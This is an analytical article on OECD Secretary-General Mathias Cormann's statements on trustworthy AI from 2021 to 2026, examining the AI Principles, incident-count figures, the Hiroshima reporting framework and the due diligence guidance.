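# Mathias Cormann's public statements on AI safety, risk and trustworthy AI

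## Cormann's office and his first statements on AI, 2021 to 2022

Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, has been Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 1 June 2021. The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly high-income democracies that produces data, policy advice and standards. Its standards have included principles on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. Cormann often speaks about AI, usually to ministers, officials and business audiences, and usually describes the goal of policy as "trustworthy" AI.

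Cormann grew up in the German-speaking part of Belgium, graduated in law from Leuven and moved to Australia in 1996. He represented Western Australia in the federal Senate and was finance minister from 2013 to 2020, longer than anyone before him, according to AP's *Mathias Cormann chosen as OECD head despite climate concerns*. The OECD (2021) announced his appointment as Secretary-General on 15 March 2021, after a seven-month selection process. He succeeded Ángel Gurría, who had held the post for 15 years. The OECD (2025) reported that member countries gave him a second and final five-year term in July 2025, starting on 1 June 2026.

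### Whose views his speeches express

The Secretary-General leads the OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, and speaks for it. Member governments, not the Secretary-General, adopt the OECD's standards, generally by consensus, through a Council of their ambassadors or at meetings of ministers. Cormann acknowledged this on his first day, telling the members, "You are the owners of this organisation" (Cormann, 2021, *Introductory Remarks by Mathias Cormann*).

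This makes it hard to infer his personal opinions from his speeches. Praising OECD standards is part of his job, and he would probably do it whatever he thought privately. If he never calls for binding AI law, that may reflect his own preference or only disagreement among OECD members. He has more freedom to choose which risks he mentions, which he puts first and how long he spends on them, so changes in emphasis are better evidence of his views than any single endorsement.

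The form of a statement matters too.

- **A delivered speech** is usually the fullest source, though staff normally help to write it and the published text can differ from what the speaker said. The OECD marked one of Gurría's speeches "As prepared for delivery".
- **A signed essay or foreword** commits him to exact wording, but it often exists to promote a report or a project.
- **A press-conference answer** is the least scripted of the four. Someone else picks the question, and he has to weigh things on the spot, so the wording may be loose.
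- **A press-release quotation** is the weakest evidence of his priorities, because the announcement has already fixed the subject and the tone.

Official strategy papers fall somewhere between Cormann's own statements and those of the OECD's members. In June 2022 Cormann set out his priorities in the OECD's *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for the 2023-24 Biennium* (2022). He wrote it in the first person, and a notice on the cover says that it does not necessarily reflect members' official views, but he had consulted the Council before writing it. The notice also places the paper under his "responsibility". This is weak evidence that the views are his own, because the OECD puts nearly the same wording on declarations that ministers negotiate among themselves.

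### The 2019 AI Principles

OECD members adopted the AI Principles in May 2019 as part of a Recommendation on AI, which the organisation describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. The principles consist of five values for those who build and use AI and five recommendations to governments.

The values are:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
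3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

Governments should invest in AI research and development, foster an inclusive "ecosystem" for AI (data, computing power and skills), and shape policies that work across borders. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market and co-operate internationally.

The Principles are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment and face no penalty for falling short. By July 2021, 46 governments had adhered, including eight from outside the OECD, and there are now 47 adherents. The Principles' legal effect has been mostly indirect. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and others have used the OECD's definition of an AI system in their own laws, regulations or guidance. Adherents revised the Principles in May 2024.

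In OECD usage, "trustworthy AI" is AI that meets the five values. The term is much broader than "safe AI", because safety shares one of the five headings with robustness and security, while another heading covers growth and well-being. A speaker who calls for trustworthy AI may be worried about dangerous malfunctions or biased lending decisions, or may hope that poorer regions will share in the gains.

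"Human-centred AI", or "human-centric" AI, is AI that people design and use to serve human well-being and respect human rights. It overlaps heavily with the first two values. In the 2019 version, the second value was called "human-centred values and fairness".

Cormann inherited both terms from his predecessor, Angel Gurría, who was using similar language in February 2019, before the Principles existed. In *Remarks by Angel Gurría*, Gurría (2019) asked a Barcelona audience how to bring "the human being" to the heart of AI. Later that year, in *Setting course for a human-centred AI*, he argued that AI could raise productivity, speed up science and help the environment, but that it needed "one critical ingredient: trust". One threat to that trust, he said, was many people's fear that AI would automate discrimination by carrying existing biases of gender, race or the justice system into software.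 He also warned of job disruption and rising inequality. His remedies included lifelong learning and schools that teach social and emotional skills and a sense of ethics alongside technical skills.

Most of what Cormann said about AI in his first two years has a precedent in that essay, so the words "trustworthy" and "human-centric" in his speeches are poor evidence of any view unique to him.

### What Cormann said in 2021 and 2022

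AI was a minor theme in Cormann's statements at first. On 7 June 2021, in his first week in office, he opened an OECD forum on digital security. In *Opening remarks by Mathias Cormann*, Cormann (2021) named cyber security and privacy as two of the biggest risks of the digital economy. He described ransomware attacks on hospitals in some detail, including a recent one in Australia, but did not mention AI.

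Three months later Cormann (2021) gave a keynote, *Trust and Connectivity*, at a digital summit in Tallinn, Estonia. He said policy makers should "maximise the benefits while better managing" the challenges, risks and disruptions, a formula that would recur for years. He mentioned AI in only one clause, at the end of a list that ran from broadband access to tax, as an example of a field that needed "values based standards". He also said digital connectivity must be "genuinely human centric", by which he meant that everyone should have the chance to take part in the digital economy and feel safe there.

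His fullest early text on AI dates from October 2021, when he introduced a panel on the Principles at the OECD's annual meeting of ministers. The OECD (2022) later published his remarks in a summary of the session. He referred to "Trustworthy AI that benefits people and planet" and then turned almost entirely to measurement:

| Subject | Figures Cormann gave |
|---|---|
| Research | Global AI research up 36% in five years |
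| Software | AI software development up 900% in five years |
| Skills | Demand up 50% in three years in countries such as France and Spain, doubled in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and almost tripled in countries such as Canada and India |
| Venture capital | More than $75 billion for AI companies in 2020, over a fifth of all such investment |
| Geography | The United States and China together attracted 80% of that capital |
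| Patents and trademarks | Five companies owned 14% of AI-related intellectual property |

From the last figure he turned to market concentration, the only AI-specific problem he raised in the speech. He did not mention bias, accidents, misuse or loss of human control. His view on skills was close to Gurría's. He said workers would need machine learning skills, but also teamwork, social and emotional skills and the ability to ask the right questions. He also promoted the OECD's role as host of the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental partnership on AI policy.

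Cormann did not necessarily think the risks unimportant. He said at the start that his colleagues would cover policy and regulation, and they did. Audrey Plonk, who headed the OECD's digital policy division, presented a framework for classifying AI systems to help governments assess their risks, and announced a planned database of AI incidents. Roberto Viola of the European Commission explained the EU's proposed AI law, which would regulate only a minority of uses and ban a few, such as social scoring by public bodies. Still, Cormann chose to use his short introduction for growth figures, and the discussion of harm at the event came from other speakers.

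A month or so later, the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global governance, picked the OECD's AI policy website for a mentoring scheme. In *The Paris Peace Forum, our new partner for trustworthy AI*, a message under his name, Cormann (2021) welcomed the help in making "AI trustworthy faster and better". He called the Principles and the website examples of governments working in partnership. He named no particular danger, but the message is promotional, so the omission is weak evidence of his views.

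A foreword he signed for a 2021 OECD report is slightly more reflective. He wrote that digital transformation would require "values-based decisions about the kind of digital future we want to create", but he was writing about digital technology as a whole.

In 2022 AI remained a sub-topic of "digital". Cormann spoke to a US Chamber of Commerce forum that May, and ISM's *Shaping a Digital Future* (2022) reported that he called for policies to seize the benefits of the digital economy and for standards on safer data transfer. The article also stressed that small firms were falling behind. The strategy paper of June 2022 ranked digital transformation third among five priorities, after economic recovery and climate. That section cited AI as an example of the "landmark standards" that the OECD should keep setting and supporting. When Cormann introduced the priority, he singled out the risk of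 the digital divide between people, firms and regions. He gave quantum computing as an example of a technological advance that the OECD had to keep up with.

The paper contains the word "existential", which some AI researchers apply to the worst outcomes of advanced AI, but Cormann used it to describe climate change.

The early record is thin and probably understates how much Cormann said about AI. An OECD list of his speeches from July to December 2021 has no title that mentions AI, but it also omits his October remarks on the Principles. The OECD billed him as a speaker at the September 2021 launch of a report on AI in finance and at a February 2022 ministerial session on AI and work. The blurb for the ministerial session, in the OECD's *Shaping coherent policies for AI* (2022), mentioned minimising AI's "potential risks" and upholding individual rights. The organisers chose that wording,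 so it is weak evidence of what Cormann himself chose to stress.

### The Gran Canaria ministerial, December 2022

On 14 and 15 December 2022, digital ministers from the OECD countries met in Gran Canaria, Spain. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier, too late to shape the agenda. Cormann spoke in a half-hour welcome session. The official account, the OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022), merges his opening remarks with those of three Spanish politicians, so no statement about AI can be attributed to him from it. It reports that together they outlined key policies and "underscored the role of the OECD" in promoting a trusted, sustainable and inclusive digital future.

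His separately recorded comments were about a different subject, a declaration ministers had just adopted on when governments may, for law enforcement and national security purposes, access personal data that companies hold. In a statement that IT Brief New Zealand quoted, Cormann called it a "landmark agreement" and said it would help data to flow between "rule-of-law democracies". The quotation is typical of a press release and shows that the OECD wanted to publicise privacy that week.

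Others at the meeting said more about AI. A background paper by OECD staff, *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (2022), warned of risks to "human rights, fairness and human agency". Panellists in a session on disinformation noted that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, had given people new ways to create and spread false material.

In the OECD's *Declaration on a Trusted, Sustainable and Inclusive Digital Future* (2022), ministers committed themselves to a "human-centric and rights-oriented digital transformation", including trustworthy and responsible use of AI. They also asked the OECD for guidance on benefiting from AI across the economy, support for workable frameworks to govern it and manage its risks, and evidence and tools, including monitoring of incidents. When Cormann promoted OECD work on AI incidents after 2022, he was carrying out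 a task that governments had already set.

### When AI entered his official biography

The OECD publishes short biographies of Cormann that list his priorities. Staff presumably write them, but the formulaic wording makes changes easy to spot.

The fourth of six priorities in the OECD's 2022 biography, *Mathias Cormann*, was to "seize the opportunities and better manage the risks in the digital economy", with no mention of AI. By 2024 the OECD had replaced this with a line about remaining a global leader on digital policy and emerging technologies, "including generative AI", which dropped the reference to risk. The biography for COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025, mentioned risks again, giving his aim as seizing "all the opportunities of the digital transformation and AI" while managing the "associated risks and disruptions". Apart from the addition of AI, this is close to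 what he had said in Tallinn in 2021.

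## Generative AI and a longer list of risks, 2023 to 2024

On 11 July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Cormann launched the OECD's annual *Employment Outlook*, which that year was largely about AI and jobs. In the press release he called recent progress in generative AI "a technological watershed with material implications in many workplaces". He said there was a need to consider longer-term policy frameworks for AI at work, and to co-operate internationally to maximise the benefits while "appropriately managing the downside risks". He had said much the same in Tallinn in 2021, though without describing a watershed.

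He went slightly further at the news conference, saying that whether the benefits would outweigh the risks "will depend on the policy actions we take", as Thomas (2023) reported for Reuters in *OECD says AI 'revolution' likely to disrupt labour markets*. The remark was almost certainly scripted, because it repeats a sentence of the *Outlook* nearly word for word. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, or TUAC (2023), which represents trade unions at the OECD, quoted the original in its response to the report. The only real difference is that in the original the outcome would "also" depend on policy. The *Outlook* then adds that governments should not halt the advance of AI at work, because there are many benefits to reap, but Thomas did not quote Cormann making this point.

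Cormann shared the launch with Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's director of employment. Their slides, *OECD Employment Outlook 2023* (Cormann and Scarpetta, 2023), began with the reassuring findings that AI had so far had little effect on employment and could improve the quality of jobs. The slides then covered the risk of automation and workers' fears of losing their jobs, followed by remedies such as training, consultation with workers and safeguards for their rights.

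### What the 27% figure measures

According to the headline figure from the launch, occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment in OECD countries. Cormann was still citing this figure in February 2026. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of jobs that AI will destroy.

*Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), the relevant chapter of the *Outlook*, uses the method of an earlier OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (Lassébie and Quintini, 2022). In 2021 experts from several fields of AI research rated how far technology could automate 98 skills and abilities. For each occupation, the researchers averaged these ratings, giving more weight to the skills that matter most in that occupation according to O*NET, a US government database. The quarter of occupations with the highest scores count as "at highest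 risk". On average across the countries covered, these occupations accounted for 27% of employment in 2019.

The threshold is therefore relative. If all occupations were the same size, the top quarter would hold 25% of jobs by definition. The average would not change even if the experts had rated every skill twice as easy to automate. The figure is more useful for comparing countries. Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic had the largest shares of employment in these occupations, while Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden had the smallest.

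Thomas reported that the highest-risk jobs were those that use more than 25 of the 100 skills that experts consider easy to automate. This threshold differs from Green's definition. It is also hard to reconcile with Lassébie and Quintini, who found that only 18 to 27% of the skills required in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable.

The 27% covers robotics and other automation technologies as well as AI. Green explained that researchers can rarely separate the effects of different technologies, because firms use them together and AI now improves many of the others. For example, an AI-powered robot can pick up objects of varying shape that older robots could not.

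This choice matters a great deal for which jobs appear to be in danger:

| Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of automation by any technology (source of the 27%) | Construction and extraction, farming, fishing and forestry; to a lesser extent production and transport | Management, community and social services |
| Exposure to progress in AI alone | Business professionals, managers, chief executives, science and engineering professionals | Food preparation assistants, farm and fishery labourers, cleaners |

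The watershed Cormann described was generative AI, which is best at writing, summarising and other office work. The 27% figure that accompanied it was mostly about manual jobs and relied on an expert survey that predated ChatGPT. The press release introduced the figure with the words "taking the effect of AI into account", which is accurate but easy to misread. The OECD (2023) summary page for the *Outlook* is clearer because it refers to "all automation technologies including AI".

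The figure also isn't a forecast, and it has no date attached. Lassébie and Quintini expected that even the highest-risk jobs would not disappear completely, but that workers would hand over some tasks and need retraining for others. Green added that the net effect of AI on employment is ambiguous in theory, because AI displaces labour from some tasks but also creates new ones. If it lowers costs enough, demand can rise and firms may hire more people for the work that remains. He found little evidence of job losses so far, but warned that losses might appear late because few firms had adopted AI and many preferred to reduce staff through retirements and resignations.

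### The unions' objections

TUAC welcomed the report's support for collective bargaining but thought it too positive about AI. Much of the *Outlook*'s favourable evidence came from the OECD's 2022 surveys of workers and employers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Two-thirds of workers who already used AI said that automation had made their jobs less dangerous or tedious. TUAC pointed out that the surveys reached only people who still had a job at their firm after it adopted AI, and that the worker survey ran online, which excluded anyone without internet access. It argued that this could produce "strong positive biases" and an "overly optimistic tone", weakening the case for urgent action.

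This objection is reasonable, and the OECD itself had conceded part of it, noting that workers whose health had suffered because of AI might have left their firms before the survey. TUAC's point about jobs is also hard to dismiss. If firms do not replace people who retire, nobody is laid off but there are fewer openings for everyone else. But the surveys did include some negative findings. Three in four workers reported that AI had increased the pace of work, and three in five worried about losing their job to it within ten years, although only about 20% were very or extremely worried.

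TUAC concluded that workers needed stronger unions and collective bargaining. Cormann mentioned neither in his quoted remarks on AI from the launch, though one of his slides with Scarpetta included the point that social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives) can lead to better outcomes. TUAC also misreported the headline figure as 27% of occupations instead of 27% of employment.

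### The 2024 revision of the AI Principles

On 3 May 2024 ministers adopted a revised version of the OECD AI Principles. They kept the five values but updated them for generative AI and for "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The OECD (2024) said the new text dealt more directly with privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity. The main changes were:

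- **Safety:** people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.
- **Information integrity:** the text now addresses false and misleading content.
- **Business conduct:** companies should act responsibly throughout an AI system's life and work with their suppliers and users to do so.
- **Transparency:** the text clarifies what information about a system counts as responsible disclosure.
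- **Environment:** sustainability gets an explicit mention.
- **Compatible rules:** governments should work together on "interoperable" policies, so that a firm can satisfy several countries' rules at once.

The safety clause comes closest to addressing the worry, common among AI safety researchers, that people could lose control of advanced systems. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post, however, says the Principles address "tangible" risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD handles through separate work on possible futures. It also defends the Principles' non-binding form, arguing that governments can adapt them to local conditions at a manageable pace. A disclaimer says the views are the bloggers' own, so they should not be attributed to Cormann.

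Cormann's own statement focused on interoperability, describing the revised Principles as a blueprint for it that would help policy makers keep pace with technology. He also called the Principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking" that promoted "innovation with humans at the centre". He mentioned the new systems' "effects on our economies and societies" but named no risks, although elsewhere in the same press release the OECD described risks "developing at an unprecedented speed and scale" and already causing real harm. Like other press-release quotations, this one is weak evidence of his priorities.

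### The Belgrade speech

In July 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) announced that they would combine their AI work in an "integrated partnership". It began with 44 countries and had 46 by February 2026. In a statement that month, the co-chairs of the merged body's council described its mission as promoting AI that is human-centric, supports growth and well-being, and is "safe, secure and trustworthy" (GPAI, 2026).

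In December 2024, the partnership met in Belgrade for its first summit after the merger. Cormann's opening speech is his fullest account of AI's risks from this period. The OECD published it with the note "Check against delivery", so he may have departed from the text.

He began with the benefits, which he called "both exciting and enormous". He listed productivity and growth, scientific breakthroughs, personalised health care and education, better decisions based on data, and environmental gains such as climate modelling and more precise farming.

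He then turned to "new and evolving risks and disruptions", naming six areas and adding "and more". The rest of the speech was mainly about what the OECD and its partners were doing. The table lists each risk beside the closest proposed work.

| Risk | Cormann's description | Closest work he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "Ethical considerations", with no example | A toolkit to help governments apply the AI Principles |
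| Labour markets | Disruption driven by AI | An AI Index that would, among other things, measure AI skills |
| Security | "Potential security threats" | A common framework for reporting AI incidents |
| Privacy | "Privacy concerns" | Nothing specific |
| Competition and inequality | Anti-competitive behaviour that makes opportunities less equal within and across markets | A database of public cloud computing resources |
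| Energy use | The high energy needs of large AI models | A technical standard for measuring AI's environmental impact |

Most of these remedies are ways of gathering and sharing information. Cormann called for "policy and regulatory best practice", ideally co-ordinated worldwide, but did not say what regulation should require. He also mentioned OECD work to monitor how companies apply the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct.

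The list is much longer than in October 2021, when market concentration was the only AI-specific problem he raised. This is limited evidence of a change in his thinking, because he did not say which risks were most serious or likely, and the speech followed a familiar order of benefits, risks to manage and then OECD projects. He also left out intellectual property and false information, two of the subjects that ministers had stressed when revising the Principles seven months earlier, and did not mention loss of human control over AI.

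The third of Cormann's four work priorities was "Strengthening AI safety". Under this heading he discussed digital security and incident reporting, whereas specialists often use "AI safety" to mean preventing AI systems from behaving in dangerous ways that their makers did not intend, or stopping people from using them to cause catastrophes. He said that AI could help to detect cyber threats but could also "amplify digital security risks". As evidence of these risks, he cited a 53-fold increase since late 2022 in generative AI incidents and hazards reported by reputable news outlets. That figure does not fit the claim very well, because it also counts faked celebrity photographs and other harms that have little to do with digital security.

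### How the OECD counts incidents

Both the 53-fold figure and a later one Cormann gave in New Delhi come from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses definitions the OECD published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

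The monitor counts news stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has worked as follows since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events".
2. Language models read summaries of the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day, and sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
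3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them can overrule the label for the event.
4. Software compares each new entry with existing ones and merges those that appear to describe the same thing.

The OECD does not independently verify the reports. It warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can count more than once.

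The categories in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are broad. On 1 December 2026, the hazards listed included a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and plans by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. One entry classed as an incident combined real cyberattacks in Canada with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. Another entry that day seems to cover the same Canadian attack. Many other entries described actual harm, such as the exposure of personal data from parole records in South Korea.

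### Fifty-three-fold or three-and-a-half-fold?

In February 2026 Cormann told a summit in New Delhi that media-reported AI incidents and hazards had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). The 2025 average was about 3.5 times the 2022 average, a much smaller rise than the 53-fold increase he had cited 14 months earlier.

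The two figures can both be correct. The Belgrade figure covered only generative AI and started in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and there were very few incidents to report. If, for illustration, there were two generative AI incidents a month at the start, a 53-fold rise would bring that to 106. If other AI incidents stayed at 90 a month, the total would only slightly more than double, from 92 to 196. Cormann did not give the starting number in Belgrade, so it is hard to judge the scale of the problem from the 53-fold rise.

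The periods also differ, and the counting methods may too. Before November 2024 the monitor used an older classifier that looked for sentences describing an AI incident. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a system that processed English-language articles and defined AI broadly enough to include simple statistical credit scoring. The OECD has been reclassifying older entries with the new method. Cormann spoke in Belgrade just after the switch and did not say which method had produced his figure.

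Even the more modest figure does not measure how much more harm AI causes. As newspapers assign more reporters to AI, they cover minor cases they would once have ignored and are more likely to mention AI when a story involves it, so the count rises even if the number of harmful events does not. The OECD acknowledges on the monitor's page that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore looks at each theme's share of coverage and tracks how attention moves between subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy.

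Harmful incidents have probably still become more common, if only because far more people use AI. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that a separate collection, the AI Incident Database, grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that its count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But that database also relies on media reports, so it has the same weakness. The falling share of AI news that is about incidents does not necessarily mean AI has become safer, because stories about product launches and the stock market can increase the total. A better measure would compare verified harms with the amount of AI use, which neither database does. Cormann told both audiences that his figures came from media reports, but did not mention the growth in AI coverage to either.

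## Voluntary company reporting and binding rules, 2023 to 2026

The OECD's incident monitor can only record harm after journalists have written about it. Cormann has also promoted a voluntary scheme that starts earlier, in which companies publish how they manage the risks of the AI they build or use. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of large advanced economies began at its summit there in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI.

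By December 2023 the G7 had agreed on a package with four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, a code of conduct and joint projects (OECD, 2024). The principles cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes the code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements. Two companies could both honestly say they follow it while testing their systems to very different standards.

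### The side event with Kishida

On 2 May 2024 Cormann appeared with Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, at a side event during the OECD's annual meeting of ministers. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), Kishida said international governance of AI was urgently needed. He also launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that voluntarily support the Hiroshima process. JURIST's *Japan PM unveils international framework for generative AI governance* quotes Kishida as saying "we must also confront the dark side of AI", and he gave disinformation as an example.

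Kishida said the principles and the code had already helped to reduce specific risks of generative AI. Probably no one could have known this, because the OECD had not yet begun collecting companies' accounts of how they applied the code.

According to the ministry's summary, Cormann praised Japan's efforts, said it was important to implement both the Hiroshima process and the revised AI Principles, and promised that the OECD would keep helping. The summary doesn't record him naming any specific risk, but it covers his remarks in one sentence and may have left things out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online and also praised the code.

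Cormann was partly promoting work that the G7 had given the OECD. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how companies apply the code. They then called on the OECD to work out how to do this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024).

### How a company reports

The OECD's answer was a public questionnaire, which it calls the reporting framework. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and its accompanying rules set out the process:

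1. **Eligibility.** The organisation must be based in an eligible country. In the first round this meant an OECD or GPAI member or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.
2. **Questions.** It fills in an online form with seven sections. They cover identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about its systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. Some questions take a yes or no with optional explanation, while others are open-ended. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours.
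3. **Attestation.** It declares that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and leaves out confidential information.
4. **Checks.** The OECD Secretariat confirms that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The Secretariat does not assess or verify the substance.
5. **Publication.** The OECD publishes the answers in full and displays the organisation's name and logo under a "HAIP Brand".
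6. **Renewal.** The organisation reports again at least every 12 months.

Companies that do not take part are left off the list but face no penalty. Those that answer every question get the same listing whether their answers are vague or detailed.

The OECD can delist a company that misses its annual update, ignores a request for further information, gives inaccurate answers or behaves in a way that contradicts its report. The Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would presumably have to notice the contradiction first. Delisting also does the company little harm, because the OECD states that listing a company does not endorse it or certify that it complies with the code. This was already the rule in 2025, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

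### Cormann's case for comparable reports

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the questionnaire in the summer of 2024. They liked that it aligned with international standards, but they found some questions repetitive, wanted clearer definitions and worried about keeping sensitive information confidential.

The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It named 13 companies that had pledged to take part. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese.

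In the press release, Cormann said the OECD was promoting "transparency, comparable reporting and co-operation", which would build "trust in AI systems". He added that letting companies "demonstrate their focus on safety, accountability, and transparency" would contribute to responsible development and use of advanced AI.

The argument depends heavily on the reports being "comparable". If customers and governments can tell careful companies from careless ones, they can reward the careful ones, which gives the rest a reason to improve. Otherwise, publishing reports might still increase trust, but careless companies would benefit too.

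Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent evidence on this in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint study by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. They reviewed the 24 reports that companies had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved.

They thought the framework was valuable. Companies told them that filling in the form helped clarify who was responsible for what and expose gaps in their policies. But the reports were hard to compare. Their length ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. About a third relied heavily on links to outside material, which companies can change or delete later.

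Most answers were also general and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which were best able to give detail, sometimes gave less of it and pointed to their own published policies.

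In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) also reported that the first 20 reports varied widely and attributed some of the variation to the unstructured form.

The study recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so they may not be typical. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. These ties would more likely soften the study's criticism than sharpen it, and its main findings rest on public reports.

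On this evidence, the first round did not deliver the comparability that Cormann had advertised. Better questions may not solve the problem, because companies can leave a voluntary scheme. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist stronger comparison if it would reveal that they are behind their competitors.

### Version 2.0

The OECD released a shorter, more structured version in May 2026 to attract smaller firms and companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them. Several questions now combine tick-box answers with written explanations, which should make it easier to count how many companies follow each practice.

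| Stage | Period | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | July to September 2024 | 20 organisations in 10 countries |
| Launch | February 2025 | 13 named companies pledged to report |
| First round | 2025 | 25 reports published |
| Version 2.0 launch | May 2026 | More than 50 companies pledged to report |
| First reports under version 2.0 | June to September 2026 | 31 reports submitted |

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports, far fewer than the number of pledges. The gap may only mean that some companies are slow to report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and its next analysis will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

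The new format has produced more useful figures. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These figures are closer to the comparison Cormann had promised, though they are still based on companies' own accounts, which the OECD has not checked.

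The OECD attributed the quotation in the May 2026 press release to Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki, not Cormann. Masaki reused much of Cormann's sentence from 2025, but replaced "safety" with "security, accountability, and transparency" and expected the result to be wider adoption of AI rather than responsible development and use. These differences do not show a change in Cormann's own views. The reused wording suggests that staff drafted both quotations.

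Cormann remained publicly associated with the scheme. He was scheduled to open an event on 2 June 2026 that presented the new version to ministers and officials, according to the agenda in the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The due diligence guidance

In February 2026 the OECD published a second voluntary tool, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, and Cormann promoted it in New Delhi the next day. Due diligence here means the steps a company takes to find, prevent and deal with harm connected to its business. The guidance applies the OECD's existing standards for multinational companies to AI. It covers companies that develop or use AI, as well as suppliers of data, hardware and finance.

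Trade unions had supported the project but were unhappy with the result. In TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, general secretary Veronica Nilsson objected that the guidance explicitly takes a "risk-agnostic approach", setting out a general procedure without discussing particular risks. Unions had wanted concrete actions for specific dangers to workers, which they could have used to show where a company fell short. Without these, she wrote, the guidance was "little more than a collection of broadly available information". She also criticised it for ignoring collective bargaining and for offering to consult workers without giving them a part in decisions about how to reduce risks.

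In a blog post supporting the guidance, OECD staff argued that a flexible procedure can cope with changing risks and with the confusing number of frameworks companies face, which define risk management differently from country to country. The guidance shows how each of its steps relates to other frameworks, so companies can avoid duplicating work. The staff also said that companies that deal with risks openly can win the trust of investors, customers and regulators, and may avoid the cost of rebuilding systems to suit each region's rules. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU backed the guidance.

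A general procedure has the advantage of flexibility, since a fixed list of AI harms would soon be out of date, but it can still include examples. The same blog post describes low pay, long hours and psychological distress among people who label and moderate data for AI models, so OECD staff knew of harms they could have cited.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, took a more moderate view in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It considered the guidance useful, though it was also disappointed that the text does not list AI's harms to people and the environment. It praised the text for setting out practical actions for each of six steps and, unlike TUAC, for its treatment of consultation with affected people. The OECD plans to add worked examples online, which could answer part of the unions' complaint if they cover workplaces.

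### What Cormann has said about binding law

Cormann does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU's AI Act, or on whether governments are regulating AI too much or too little. He has clearly supported voluntary reporting and making countries' rules compatible, but neither implies that he opposes legislation.

Support for compatible rules presupposes that countries will have rules, some of which will be laws. In New Delhi, Cormann said that the due diligence guidance would help companies with "a growing landscape of rules, regulations, and voluntary frameworks", according to the Digital Watch transcript. He did not say whether he welcomed the growth. In Belgrade, he had been no more specific about regulation.

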